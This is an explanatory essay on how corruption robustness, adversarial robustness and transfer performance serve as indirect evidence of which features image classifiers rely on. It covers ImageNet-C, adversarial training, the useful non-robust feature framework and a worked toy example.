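# Corruption robustness and transfer as indirect evidence of the features an image classifier relies on

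## Background: three ways to test an image classifier

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns one label from a fixed list, such as "toucan" or "pelican". Researchers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy, the share of test images it labels correctly. Accuracy does not show which features of the image led to the label. A feature here is any function of the image that the classifier can compute and use, whether or not a person could name it. Two classifiers with the same accuracy on ordinary test images may use different features, so researchers need another way to find out which features each one uses.

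Suppose that every cat in a collection of photographs has pointed ears and a certain texture of fur. A classifier that responds only to the outline of the ears and one that responds only to the fur will label these photographs equally well, and testing them on more photographs of the same kind will never distinguish them. Blurring the fur will distinguish them, because the fur then no longer carries the same information as the ears. Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* that several classifiers can fit the training data and generalise to new images while using different information.

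Networks with nearly the same accuracy on ordinary images can differ much more on altered ones. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained one standard network 50 times, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the random choices made in training. The copies averaged 75.9% accuracy on ordinary images, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7% and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. Hosseini, Xiao and colleagues (2018), in *Assessing Shape Bias Property of Convolutional Neural Networks*, used photographic negatives, which keep an object's shape but change its colours. They found that networks with similar accuracy on ordinary images differed greatly on the negatives. According to *Cognitive Psychology for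 Deep Neural Networks* (2017), even networks with the same design and almost the same accuracy can differ in how strongly their decisions follow shape.

### Networks, ImageNet and the penultimate layer

Nearly all current image classifiers are neural networks. A network is a chain of layers, each of which applies a simple function to the outputs of earlier layers. Adjustable numbers called weights determine what each function does. The last layer produces a score for every possible label, and the classifier chooses the label with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights step by step to reduce the loss, a number that is large when the network assigns a low probability to the correct label.

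The penultimate layer, the one just before the last, outputs a list of numbers for each image, 2,048 of them in the widely used network ResNet-50. The last layer computes a score for each label, such as "toucan", by multiplying each of these numbers by a weight for that label and adding up the results. All the complicated processing happens before this step, and the final decision only compares the weighted sums. For this reason, *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) treats the outputs of the penultimate layer as the features that a deep network uses.

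Most experiments on this subject start from ImageNet, a collection of more than 14 million photographs in over 20,000 categories, which *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes as the work of many online annotators. "ImageNet" usually means the 1,000-category subset used in an annual competition that began in 2010. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) recounts the competition's history. The subset has 1,281,167 training images and 50,000 test images, according to *Towards Reliable Test-Time Adaptation* (2025). The usual score is top-1 error, the percentage of test images for which the network's highest-scoring label is wrong.

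### Corruptions

*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced the standard test of how accurately a classifier labels degraded images. Its dataset, ImageNet-C, consists of the 50,000 ImageNet test images corrupted by a program in 15 ways.

| Group | Corruption types | What they imitate |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse | Low light, the discreteness of light, bit errors |
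| Blur | Defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom | Poor focus, patterned glass, a moving camera |
| Weather | Snow, frost, fog, brightness | Precipitation, ice on the lens, mist, changing daylight |
| Digital | Contrast, elastic, pixelation, JPEG | Lighting conditions, local stretching, low resolution, file compression |

Each type comes at five severities, which makes 75 versions of every image and 3.75 million images in total. The mildest versions look almost normal. The damage at the fifth severity often hides the object, so *SwordBench* (2026), a benchmark for altering a network's internal representations, leaves that level out. Hendrycks and Dietterich ask researchers not to train on the 15 test corruptions, because a classifier trained on them would look more robust than it is. They supply four other corruptions for tuning a method: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter and saturation.

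A simple average of errors over the 15 types would give the most weight to the hardest ones. Fog, for instance, usually hides an object more than a change in brightness does. Hendrycks and Dietterich therefore divide a classifier's errors by those of AlexNet, the network that won the ImageNet competition in 2012. If $E_{s,c}^{f}$ is the top-1 error of classifier $f$ on corruption $c$ at severity $s$, the Corruption Error is

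$$\mathrm{CE}_c^{f} = \frac{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{f}}{\sum_{s=1}^{5} E_{s,c}^{\mathrm{AlexNet}}}$$

The mean of this quantity over the 15 types is the mean corruption error, or mCE. Papers report both as percentages, so AlexNet scores 100 by definition, and lower scores are better.

AlexNet's error on brightness, for example, averages 56.5% over the five severities, for a sum of 282.5. ResNet-50's error averages about 32.2%, for a sum of 161. Dividing 161 by 282.5 gives 0.57, a Corruption Error of 57. For Gaussian noise, the average errors are 88.6% for AlexNet and about 70.9% for ResNet-50, which gives a Corruption Error of 80. Averaging the Corruption Errors for all 15 corruptions gives ResNet-50 an mCE of 76.7.

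A classifier can have a low mCE simply because it is more accurate on all images, including clean ones. To isolate the effect of corruption, Hendrycks and Dietterich also define a relative version, which subtracts each network's error on clean images before dividing by AlexNet's result. ResNet-50 has a clean error of 23.9% and AlexNet has one of 43.5%. Gaussian noise adds about 47 percentage points to ResNet-50's error and about 45 to AlexNet's, a ratio of 1.04. ResNet-50 therefore performs slightly worse than AlexNet under this noise on the relative measure, although it performs better on the plain one.

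*Beyond Accuracy* (Hesse, Bağcı and colleagues, 2025) uses a third convention, reporting accuracy on corrupted images as a fraction of accuracy on clean ones. For ResNet-50 the fraction is 0.51. Its clean accuracy is 76%, so its corruption accuracy (the share of corrupted images it labels correctly) is about 39%. Comparisons between studies have to account for these differences in scale.

Researchers still regularly use ImageNet-C. *Suppress and Diversify* (2026), for example, reports mCE on it and on two later datasets that add 10 and 12 corruptions.

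### Attacks and adversarial training

An adversarial example is an image that someone has altered very slightly, with a particular classifier in view, so that the classifier mislabels it. The alteration is often invisible to a person. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, gave a quick recipe for making one. Training computes how the loss changes with each weight, and the same calculus shows how the loss changes with each pixel value. The attacker raises every pixel value for which an increase would raise the loss, lowers every other, and moves all of them by the same tiny amount $\varepsilon$:

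$$x_{\mathrm{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

Here $x$ is the image, $y$ its correct label, $\theta$ the network's weights and $L$ the loss. In their ImageNet demonstration $\varepsilon$ was 0.007, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record, and this was enough to change the network's predicted label.

Every attack needs a limit on the size of the change, because otherwise an attacker could replace a picture of a toucan with one of a pelican. One common limit is that no pixel value may change by more than $\varepsilon$ (the $\ell_\infty$ norm). Another is that the square root of the sum of the squared changes must stay below $\varepsilon$ (the $\ell_2$ norm), which permits a larger change in a few pixels if the rest barely change. Accuracy under attack means little without the limit, because any classifier's accuracy falls as the limit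 grows.

In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) favour a stronger attack called projected gradient descent. It takes many small steps of the kind just described, and whenever a step leaves the permitted region, it moves the image back to the nearest permitted point. Even this attack only approximates the most damaging change, so the accuracy measured under it is an upper bound on accuracy under the worst permitted change. A better attack might find failures that this one missed.

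The same paper states the aim of adversarial training, the main method for making networks resist such attacks, in one formula:

$$\min_{\theta} \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big( \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \Big)$$

$S$ is the set of permitted changes, and $\delta$ is one change from that set. The inner maximum is the attack, which finds the change that raises the loss most for fixed weights. The outer minimum is training, which finds the weights that minimize this worst-case loss, averaged over images and labels. In practice, the program attacks each batch of training images using the current weights, then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the attacked images before moving to the next batch. The limit on $\delta$ during training is called the budget. With a budget of zero, the formula reduces to ordinary training, which produces what is called a standard model.

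Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues estimate that adversarial training adds up to fifty times the computation of standard training. They also say that a classifier trained to resist one kind of change, such as changes within an $\ell_\infty$ limit, may not resist another.

### The average case and the worst case

Corruption accuracy and attack accuracy both describe what happens when images change, but they answer different questions. Write $f(x)$ for the label that the classifier gives to image $x$. Corruption accuracy is an average over a fixed list $C$ of corruptions,

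$$\mathbb{E}_{c \sim C} \; P\big(f(c(x)) = y\big)$$

and attack accuracy is the probability that no permitted change at all produces an error:

$$P\big(f(x+\delta) = y \ \text{ for every } \delta \in S\big)$$

A single harmful direction among millions of harmless ones barely affects the average but is enough to make an image count as a worst-case failure.

An attacker's alteration can affect a classifier far more than a random one of the same size, and an argument from Goodfellow and colleagues explains why. A simple classifier might compute one weighted sum of 150,000 pixel values, with each weight either 0.01 or −0.01. An attacker who moves each pixel by 0.007 in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the sum by 0.007 × 0.01 × 150,000, or 10.5. If coin tosses decide the direction for each pixel, the effects mostly cancel. The expected shift is then zero, and its typical size is 0.007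 × 0.01 × √150,000, or about 0.03. The attacker's alteration therefore has nearly 400 times the effect, and the ratio grows with the number of pixels. Real networks are not linear, but Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues note that they behave almost linearly close to a typical image, and that it usually takes very strong random noise to fool one.

Training with random noise prepares a network poorly for attacks. On a dataset of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues found that a network trained with random noise mislabelled 86.2% of attacked images, compared with 17.9% for an adversarially trained network.

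The changes in ImageNet-C also differ from adversarial changes in size. They are mostly visible, and at high severities they far exceed the usual attack limits. A blurred or foggy image normally lies outside the region an attack may search, so a guarantee that holds within the limit does not by itself cover such images.

### Transfer to new tasks

The last test uses unaltered images and measures how well a network trained on ImageNet works for another task, such as telling flower species apart. Kornblith, Shlens and Le (2018) set the pattern for most later studies in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, which uses 12 datasets with subjects including everyday objects, car and aircraft models, pets, textures and scenes.

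In fixed-feature transfer, the network's weights stay unchanged. The researcher runs each image of the new task through the network and records the outputs of the penultimate layer. A simple classifier replaces the last layer and learns to predict the new labels from those outputs. Kornblith and colleagues used logistic regression, which again works with weighted sums. Their smallest dataset, Oxford 102 Flowers, has 2,040 training photographs of 102 species. If the simple classifier succeeds, the network's features must already contain the relevant information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

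In full-network transfer, the researcher starts with the ImageNet weights, attaches a new last layer, and trains every weight on the new task. This usually gives higher accuracy but takes more computation. The further training can also change the original features, which makes the result harder to interpret as a description of them. Kornblith and colleagues therefore also trained the same network designs from random weights, to separate the effect of the design from that of the ImageNet weights.

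In *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) applied both procedures to standard and adversarially trained networks. They linked successful transfer to the idea that adversarial training improves a network's features.

### The two indirect inferences

An attack probes the classifier's weak points directly, while corruption and transfer scores require a further inference to support a conclusion about whether it relies on brittle features. A feature is brittle if it predicts the label on ordinary images but stops doing so after a specified kind of small change.

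If a classifier stays accurate on images corrupted by noise, blur, weather and digital effects, that suggests it relies little on brittle features. Good transfer, where a network's learned features work well on new tasks, suggests that most of those features are not brittle.

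## What it means to rely on a brittle feature

Both inferences lead to a conclusion about whether a classifier relies on brittle features. The usual definition of a brittle feature comes from Ilyas and colleagues, who call it a useful, non-robust feature. They define it for a task with two labels, such as cat ($y = +1$) and dog ($y = -1$), and the definition extends easily to more labels.

### Usefulness and robust usefulness

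Ilyas and colleagues represent a feature as a function $f$ that turns an image $x$ into a single number, such as a measure of how furry the image looks. They shift and scale each feature so that it has mean zero and variance one over the whole distribution of images:

$$\mathbb{E}[f(x)] = 0, \qquad \mathbb{E}[f(x)^2] = 1$$

Without this step, multiplying a feature by ten would make it appear ten times as useful. The usefulness of a feature is the average product of its value and the label:

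$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[\,y \cdot f(x)\,\big]$$

A feature that tends to be positive for cats and negative for dogs has a positive average. If cats and dogs are equally common, this average is the correlation between the feature and the label, so it cannot exceed 1. Reversing the sign of a feature with a negative average makes it useful.

Robust usefulness is the same average while an attacker interferes with the feature:

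$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\inf_{\delta \in \Delta(x)} y \cdot f(x+\delta)\Big]$$

$\Delta(x)$ is the set of changes that the attacker may make to image $x$. The infimum is the lowest value to which those changes can push $y \cdot f$, so the attacker chooses the most damaging change for each image separately. A feature is robust if the average of these lowest values is above zero. A useful, non-robust feature has a usefulness clearly above zero but a robust usefulness below zero, so under attack it points, on average, to the wrong label.

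Suppose a number measured from an image equals $0.3y$ plus random noise with a standard deviation of 0.05. Its standard deviation over all images is $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.05^2}$, or about 0.304, so its usefulness is 0.3 / 0.304, or 0.99. If an attacker can move the number by 0.4, its robust usefulness is (0.3 − 0.4) / 0.304, or −0.33, so it is brittle even though it predicts the label almost perfectly on ordinary images.

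A feature whose usefulness falls from 0.9 to 0.01 under attack still counts as robust because the dividing line is at zero, although the feature has lost nearly all its value to a classifier. *Useful nonrobust features are ubiquitous in biomedical images* (2026) uses a similar dividing line for many labels, where a feature for one class is non-robust if it correlates with some other class instead after the attack.

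In this framework, a classifier decides by the sign of a weighted sum of its features, much as the last layer of a network does. Standard training weights features only by how useful they are, so it does not favor a robust feature over an equally useful brittle one. In adversarial training, the attack makes brittle features point to the wrong label, so any weight on them raises the loss.

The framework grew out of *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (2018), which compares the weights that standard and adversarial training give to individual pixels. The standard classifier used even pixels that correlated very weakly with the label, while the adversarially trained one used only a few strongly correlated pixels. Giving a standard classifier access to more of the weakly correlated pixels raised its ordinary accuracy and lowered its robustness.

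*Kernels, Data & Physics* (2023) explains this pattern with a toy problem. One input matches the label 90% of the time, and many other inputs each correlate with it only weakly. A classifier that uses only the strong input is right 90% of the time. Combining the weak inputs gives higher accuracy, but an attacker can overturn them. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) uses the same picture to build artificial data from large-amplitude robust features and a greater number of small-amplitude non-robust features, and describes this as an approximation.

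### Brittle under which changes?

A feature is brittle only with respect to a particular set of changes $\Delta$. If the attacker in the example above can move the number by only 0.1, the feature's robust usefulness is (0.3 − 0.1) / 0.304, or 0.66, so the same feature is robust.

The kind of change matters as well as its size. A pattern of fine, high-contrast stripes survives tiny changes to the pixel values, but blurring the image removes it. Tramèr and Boneh (2019), in *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, proved that in a simple statistical setting, increasing robustness to one type of change must reduce robustness to another. They also trained networks on handwritten digits against three attacks at once, each using a different measure of the size of a change. These networks reached only 50% accuracy under attack, partly because of gradient masking, in which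 a network's gradients become uninformative and mislead the attacks that depend on them.

A definition made for corruptions differs further. *Suppress and Diversify* considers a value $z$ somewhere inside a network and the value $\hat{z}$ at the same place after a corruption such as fog. The feature is $\gamma$-robust for that corruption if

$$D(z, \hat{z}) < \gamma$$

where $D$ is a normalised measure of distance. In the paper's measurements, $D$ is the size of the change in the feature divided by the size of the change in the image. The label $y$ does not appear. The paper states that robustness in this sense is independent of any effect on predictions, and it examines the connection with accuracy separately.

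A feature can therefore be robust by one definition but not the other. A feature with the same value for every image is perfectly robust by the corruption definition, although it is useless. Conversely, suppose that a feature is +10 for cats and −10 for dogs, and that fog shrinks these values to +5 and −5. This large change may make the feature fail the corruption definition. But the feature still separates cats from dogs as well as before, so Ilyas and colleagues would count it as robust to fog.

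### Brittle and spurious features

A spurious feature predicts the label in the training data without belonging to the object. Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, contrast spurious features with core features. In their mathematical model, the correct answer depends on the image only through the core features, and anyone who knows those learns nothing more from the spurious ones. Whether a feature is spurious depends on why it predicts the label, and whether it is brittle depends on what small changes do to it. All four combinations are possible:

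| | Belongs to the object | Spurious |
|---|---|---|
| **Robust to small pixel changes** | The outline of a dog | The green field behind the dog |
| **Brittle** | The fine detail of a cat's whiskers | A faint pattern from the camera that took most of the dog pictures |

Backgrounds are the standard example of a robust but spurious feature. An attacker who can change each pixel only slightly cannot turn a lake into a forest, so a classifier can become more accurate under attack by using the lake to recognise water birds. Moayeri and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks often depend on backgrounds more than standard ones do.

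They also created a robust spurious feature in CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by slightly raising the red values in most images of five classes and the green values in most images of the other five. When the test images had the same tints, the trained network was more accurate under attack the more closely the tint followed the class. Accuracy under attack rose by up to four times as much as accuracy on unattacked images. The example is contrived, but it shows that a network can become harder to attack by using a feature that has nothing to do with the object.

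A classifier can also be too robust. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) studied a handwritten-digit network that was mathematically proven to keep its correct answer on 87% of the test images under any change of up to 0.4 per pixel. The researchers then altered digits within this limit until people read them as different digits. The network's answers matched people's on 60% of the images altered by a program. On those altered by hand, they matched on 12%, which is no better than guessing. The network's features were robust and predicted the dataset's labels, but they did not track which digit a person would see.

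A brittle feature may also belong to the object. Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021) propose in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* that many brittle features respond to small parts of meaningful patterns, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. To test this, they trained a CIFAR-10 classifier on data in which only brittle features were useful, then tested it on images in which only robust features were useful. If the two kinds of feature came from unrelated patterns, the classifier should have scored about 10%, which is chance. It scored between 21% and 23% on the test images made with adversarially trained networks.

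Some robust information may have leaked into the training data, so Springer and colleagues ran a stricter version in which the robust features pointed to the wrong class. They regard the resulting accuracy of 11% to 14% as a lower bound on what brittle parts of meaningful patterns can explain, since the misleading robust features lower the score. The experiment is better evidence that such features exist than of how common they are.

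### Sensitivity and reliance

A classifier is sensitive to a feature if changing the feature changes its output. It relies on the feature if it loses accuracy when the feature no longer carries information about the label. *Discussion and Author Responses* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2019), a reply to comments on the work of Ilyas and colleagues, explains the difference by describing two possible worlds.

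In World 1, adversarial examples come from flaws in the classifier. It gives a large weight to some feature that does not help with natural images, so an attacker can produce either label by changing that feature slightly. In World 2, an attack reverses features that the classifier needs to classify natural images correctly. The classifier is sensitive to the attacked features in both worlds, but it relies on them only in World 2. Removing them there lowers its accuracy, while repairing the flaw in World 1 does not.

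Engstrom and colleagues conclude from their experiments that attacks made with standard methods reverse useful features. They add that they never meant to claim every adversarial example works this way.

*Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too* (Nakkiran, 2019) used an artificial task to show that a classifier can also be sensitive to small changes without relying on a useful brittle feature. Every image is entirely black or entirely white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of the labels are wrong. On a scale where black is −1 and white is +1, a simple weighted sum of the pixels withstands any change of up to 0.9 per pixel. Nakkiran trained a neural network on 10,000 of these images until it fitted 99.9% of the labels, including the wrong ones. Changing each pixel by 0.01 could then reverse the network's answer on almost every test image. The task contains no brittle feature that could help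 a classifier. The sensitivity came from fitting the wrong labels, and a network trained for only one pass through the data was robust.

Nakkiran also produced attacks of this kind on ordinary photographs. Each step pushed one CIFAR-10 network towards a chosen wrong label while keeping ten other networks, trained on the same task, at the correct label. These attacks succeeded 98.6% of the time against their target but produced the chosen label in a newly trained network only 0.8% of the time. Standard attacks of the same size produced the chosen label in the new network 52.1% of the time. Independently trained networks tend to learn the same useful features, so an attack that fools only one of them probably exploits a flaw peculiar to that network.

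Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, turned this reasoning into a measurement. They trained four more copies of the attacked network from different random seeds and measured how much the attack changed the copies' average output. They then divided that change by the typical difference in output between ordinary images of the two classes. A score near 1 means that the copies respond to the altered image much as they do to ordinary images of the new class, so the attack has changed features that the networks share. A score near 0 indicates a flaw specific to the attacked network, which Crawford and colleagues call an adversarial bug.

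On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the successful weak attacks on a standard network were bugs, while most stronger attacks changed shared features. Adversarial training protected against both. A rise in accuracy under attack after adversarial training can therefore come partly from removing bugs, without changing which useful features the network relies on. The method assumes that copies of a network learn the same features, and Crawford and colleagues expect this to fail for some designs and datasets, especially where accuracy varies a lot between copies.

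Reliance has a standard measure in statistics. Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018), in *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, take one variable and give each case the value that belongs to another case chosen at random. They then compare the model's expected loss after the switch with its original loss:

$$\mathrm{MR}(f) = \frac{e_{\text{switch}}(f)}{e_{\text{orig}}(f)}$$

A value of 1 means that the model does not rely on the variable, and a value of 2 means that its loss doubles when the variable is switched. Switching breaks the link between the variable and the label but leaves the variable's distribution unchanged. Adding heavy noise would also break the link, but it would give the model values absent from its training data, so the resulting errors would reflect sensitivity as well as reliance.

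Photographs don't come with variables that researchers can switch, so researchers use substitutes. For example, *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (Burgert, Stoll and colleagues, 2025) measures reliance by suppressing shape, texture or colour.

Attack accuracy and reliance on brittle features are different quantities. On Nakkiran's black and white images, the network's attack accuracy is close to zero although the data offer no brittle feature to rely on. Some research still treats the two as equivalent, including *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026), which examines ways to protect the privacy of training data.

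### Goh's objection: mixtures of features

The formal definition does not fully separate sensitivity from reliance either. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, demonstrates this with linear features, which are weighted sums of the pixel values, scaled to unit variance. If $a$ is the list of weights and $\varepsilon$ is the limit on the attack, robust usefulness splits into two terms:

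$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\inf_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} y f(x+\delta)\Big] = \mathbb{E}[y f(x)] - \varepsilon\,\frac{\|a\|_*}{\|a\|_\Sigma}$$

The first term is the usefulness of the feature. In the second, $\|a\|_\Sigma$ is the standard deviation of the weighted sum over ordinary images, and $\varepsilon\|a\|_*$ is the furthest an attacker can move the sum. When the limit applies to each pixel separately, $\|a\|_*$ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. A feature is therefore brittle if an attacker can move it far compared with its normal variation.

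Goh examined the main directions of variation in CIFAR-10 images of trucks and frogs. The directions that correspond to fine patterns were both less useful and less robust than the others, and none stood out as both useful and brittle. Goh then built useful, brittle features in two ways. The first was to add up many brittle features that are almost useless individually but together predict the label, which is close to what Ilyas and colleagues had in mind. The second was to mix a robust, useful feature with a brittle, useless one. This mixture meets the definition of a useful, non-robust feature because its robust part predicts the label and its brittle part makes it fail under attack, even though the brittle part carries no information about the label.

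Nakkiran makes a more sweeping criticism, that the definition is vacuous. For every robust feature, one can construct a non-robust one by keeping the robust feature's values on every image in the distribution and reversing them on slightly altered images that never occur in the data. The two features are equally useful and differ only on attacked images.

Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows mixtures, but argue that their experiments rule mixtures out as the explanation of their results. They trained new classifiers on attacked images labelled with the attacker's target class. An attack on a mixture would reverse only its useless part. The robust part would still indicate the original class but would now be paired with the target label, so a classifier trained on these images would learn a false association and fail on ordinary images. Their classifiers did better on ordinary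 images than this would predict. Engstrom and colleagues agree with Goh that a more precise definition is a matter for future research.

The reply answers Goh's objection for those experiments, but it does not fix the problem with the definition. When a different classifier fails a robustness test, we cannot tell from the failure alone whether the brittle part of its score was useful.

### Three classifiers

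An artificial example with exact numbers distinguishes between the possibilities. Each "image" is a list of 102 numbers, and the label $y$ is +1 or −1 with equal probability. All noise is independent and normally distributed.

- The strong cue is $2y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 1.
- The meaningless input is noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and has no connection with $y$.
- Each of the 100 fine inputs is $0.3y$ plus noise with a standard deviation of 0.05, like the number in the first example above.

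Classifier A uses the sign of the strong cue. Classifier B adds 100 times the meaningless input to the strong cue and uses the sign of the sum. Classifier C uses the sign of the average of the fine inputs. The table gives their accuracy in percent. Shuffling an input means randomly exchanging its values between images, as Fisher and colleagues do.

| Test | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 |
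| Random noise of standard deviation 0.6 on every input | 95.7 | 51 | 100 |
| Attack of up to 0.4 on every input | 94.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Strong cue shuffled | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Meaningless input shuffled | 97.7 | 97.7 | 100 |
| Fine inputs shuffled | 97.7 | 97.7 | 50 |

Each classifier's accuracy depends on the ratio of signal to noise in its total. For A the ratio is 2 to 1, so its normally distributed total falls on the correct side of zero 97.7% of the time. The added noise raises the standard deviation to $\sqrt{1^2 + 0.6^2}$, or 1.17, which lowers the ratio to 1.71 and the accuracy to 95.7%. The attack instead lowers the signal from 2 to 1.6 and leaves the noise at 1, which lowers the accuracy to 94.5%.

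On ordinary images, the meaningless input adds noise of only 100 × 0.001, or 0.1, to B's total. B makes about one extra error in 2,000 images as a result, so training on ordinary images would do little to reduce the weight of 100. The same weight turns the added noise of 0.6 into noise of 60, which is far larger than the signal of 2 and leaves B close to guessing. An attacker can move B's total by more than 40 and reverse every answer.

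Averaging 100 fine inputs leaves C's signal at 0.3 and reduces the noise from 0.05 to 0.005. The added noise makes each fine input unreliable, but the errors mostly cancel, and the average has a standard deviation of 0.06. The signal is still five times as large, so C makes about one error in three million images. The attacker's changes add up instead of canceling, as in Goodfellow and colleagues' argument. Each change is smaller than the typical random one, but together they move the average from 0.3 to −0.1, so C is wrong every time.

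B thus fails the noise test even though it doesn't rely on a brittle feature. It is a hundred times as sensitive to the meaningless input as to the strong cue, but shuffling the meaningless input doesn't change its accuracy. C passes the noise test although it relies only on features that are brittle under an attack of 0.4, and shuffling those features reduces its accuracy to chance.

B is also an example of Goh's mixture. Its total has a usefulness of 0.89, and Goh's formula gives a robust usefulness of 0.89 − 0.4 × 101 / 2.24, or about −17. By the formal definition, the total is a useful, non-robust feature. All the information comes from the robust part, but this is visible only when the two parts are shuffled separately.

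C's success also depends on the noise being independent across inputs. If one random shift with a standard deviation of 0.6 affected all the fine inputs of an image equally, averaging would not reduce it, and C's accuracy would fall to 69%, while A's would still be 95.7%.

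## The argument from corruption accuracy

A corruption that erased every brittle feature and left the rest of the image intact would measure reliance directly, because the lost accuracy would be exactly the part that depended on brittle features. The argument from corruption accuracy treats noise, blur, fog and the other ImageNet-C corruptions as an approximation to this ideal. It has three premises:

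1. The corruptions destroy brittle features and spare the others.
2. The accuracy that a classifier loses on corrupted images comes from lost features, not from another fault.
3. The classifier's training data contained no similar images.

The conclusion is that a classifier which loses little accuracy relies little on brittle features.

If premise 1 is false, a classifier can rely on brittle features that survive the corruption, as classifier C did under random noise. If premise 3 is false, the classifier may have learned to handle one corruption while still relying on features that other small changes destroy. The section "Which features each corruption removes" tests premise 1, and "When the model has already seen the corruption" tests premise 3.

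Premise 2 matters most when the accuracy loss is large. Other faults normally add to the loss, so when it is near zero, neither lost features nor other faults can be contributing much. But losses are rarely that small. ResNet-50, for example, loses about 37 percentage points on ImageNet-C. In practice, researchers compare two classifiers and infer that the one with the smaller loss relies less on brittle features. This inference fails if the classifiers differ in some other fault.

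### Errors in noise and nearby attacks

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, supply the main support for the argument, a geometric link between errors in random noise and adversarial examples. Think of an image as a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value. Suppose that the boundary beyond which the classifier gives a wrong label is flat and lies at a distance $d$ from the image. Random noise adds an independent, normally distributed value with standard deviation $s$ to every pixel value. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary matters. That part is also normally distributed with standard deviation $s$, however many pixels the image has. The classifier errs when it exceeds $d$, so the error rate $p$ fixes the distance:

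$$p = \Phi(-d/s), \qquad d = -s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

$\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below $t$. For an error rate $p$ of 1%, $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is −2.33, so the boundary is at $2.33s$.

The noise as a whole is far longer than that, typically $s\sqrt{n}$ for an image with $n$ values. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the length is about $388s$. If 1% of noisy images at that distance fool the classifier, an attacker can fool it with a change about 167 times smaller. Ford and colleagues give the example of CIFAR-10 images, which have 3,072 values. With $s = 0.1$ and an error rate of 1%, the noise has a length of about 5.54 and the boundary is at a distance of 0.23.

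A low error rate in noise is thus a good sign, because it implies that the boundary is farther away, which leaves an attacker less room to reverse brittle features. But this distance grows slowly as the error rate falls. Cutting the rate from 1% to 0.1% increases the distance only from $2.33s$ to $3.09s$, and doubling the original distance requires an error rate below two in a million. A classifier can therefore make very few errors in noise and still fail under a small attack.

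Real boundaries are not flat, so Ford and colleagues checked the relation on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. For each test image, they found the noise level that produced a 1% error rate and used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. Most images lay close to the predicted line. Adversarial training and training on noisy images both increased the noise the networks tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. The adversarially trained network departed most from the line; its nearest errors were farther away than its noise results predicted.

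Inferring the worst case from an average error rate relies on the assumption that the boundary is flat. The error rate is the share of noisy images that are misclassified, and it doesn't show where those errors lie. A classifier that errs on an image only when the noise is longer than about $390s$ would also have an error rate of 1% on the large images above, but its nearest error would be at $390s$ instead of $2.33s$. Errors could also form a thin spike that almost touches the clean image but that random noise rarely hits.

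Part of the result holds without the assumption. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality implies that, for any classifier with an error rate $p$ below one half, the median distance from a *noisy* image to the nearest error is at most $-s\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$. A flat boundary reaches this limit exactly, and Ford and colleagues found that five networks came close to it. However, the inequality guarantees errors only near typical noisy images, and an attacker usually starts from a clean one.

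The one clear exception to the pattern was Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained network for handwritten digits. It resists small changes to each pixel, but under noise with a standard deviation of 0.3 it was 78.2% accurate, against 96.9% for a standard network. It seems to have learned to convert each pixel to black or white, which cancels small changes but doesn't help against large ones.

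Even where the relation holds, it connects errors under noise to the distance to the decision boundary, not to particular features. Classifiers B and C in the earlier example both have flat boundaries and obey the relation exactly, but only C relies on brittle features.

The link is also weaker for corruptions other than noise. Ford and colleagues tested four CIFAR-10 networks on a corrupted version of that dataset. The table shows some of the accuracies for three of them, in percent, averaged over five severities. It leaves out the fourth, which was trained with stronger noise and averaged 74.7% over all corruption types.

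| Corruption | Standard training | Adversarial training | Training with mild noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| All types tested | 76.3 | 80.9 | 81.2 |
| Shot noise | 59.3 | 82.8 | 91.8 |
| Glass blur | 51.1 | 80.2 | 79.6 |
| Fog | 90.4 | 72.7 | 71.5 |
| Contrast | 92.2 | 77.0 | 58.9 |

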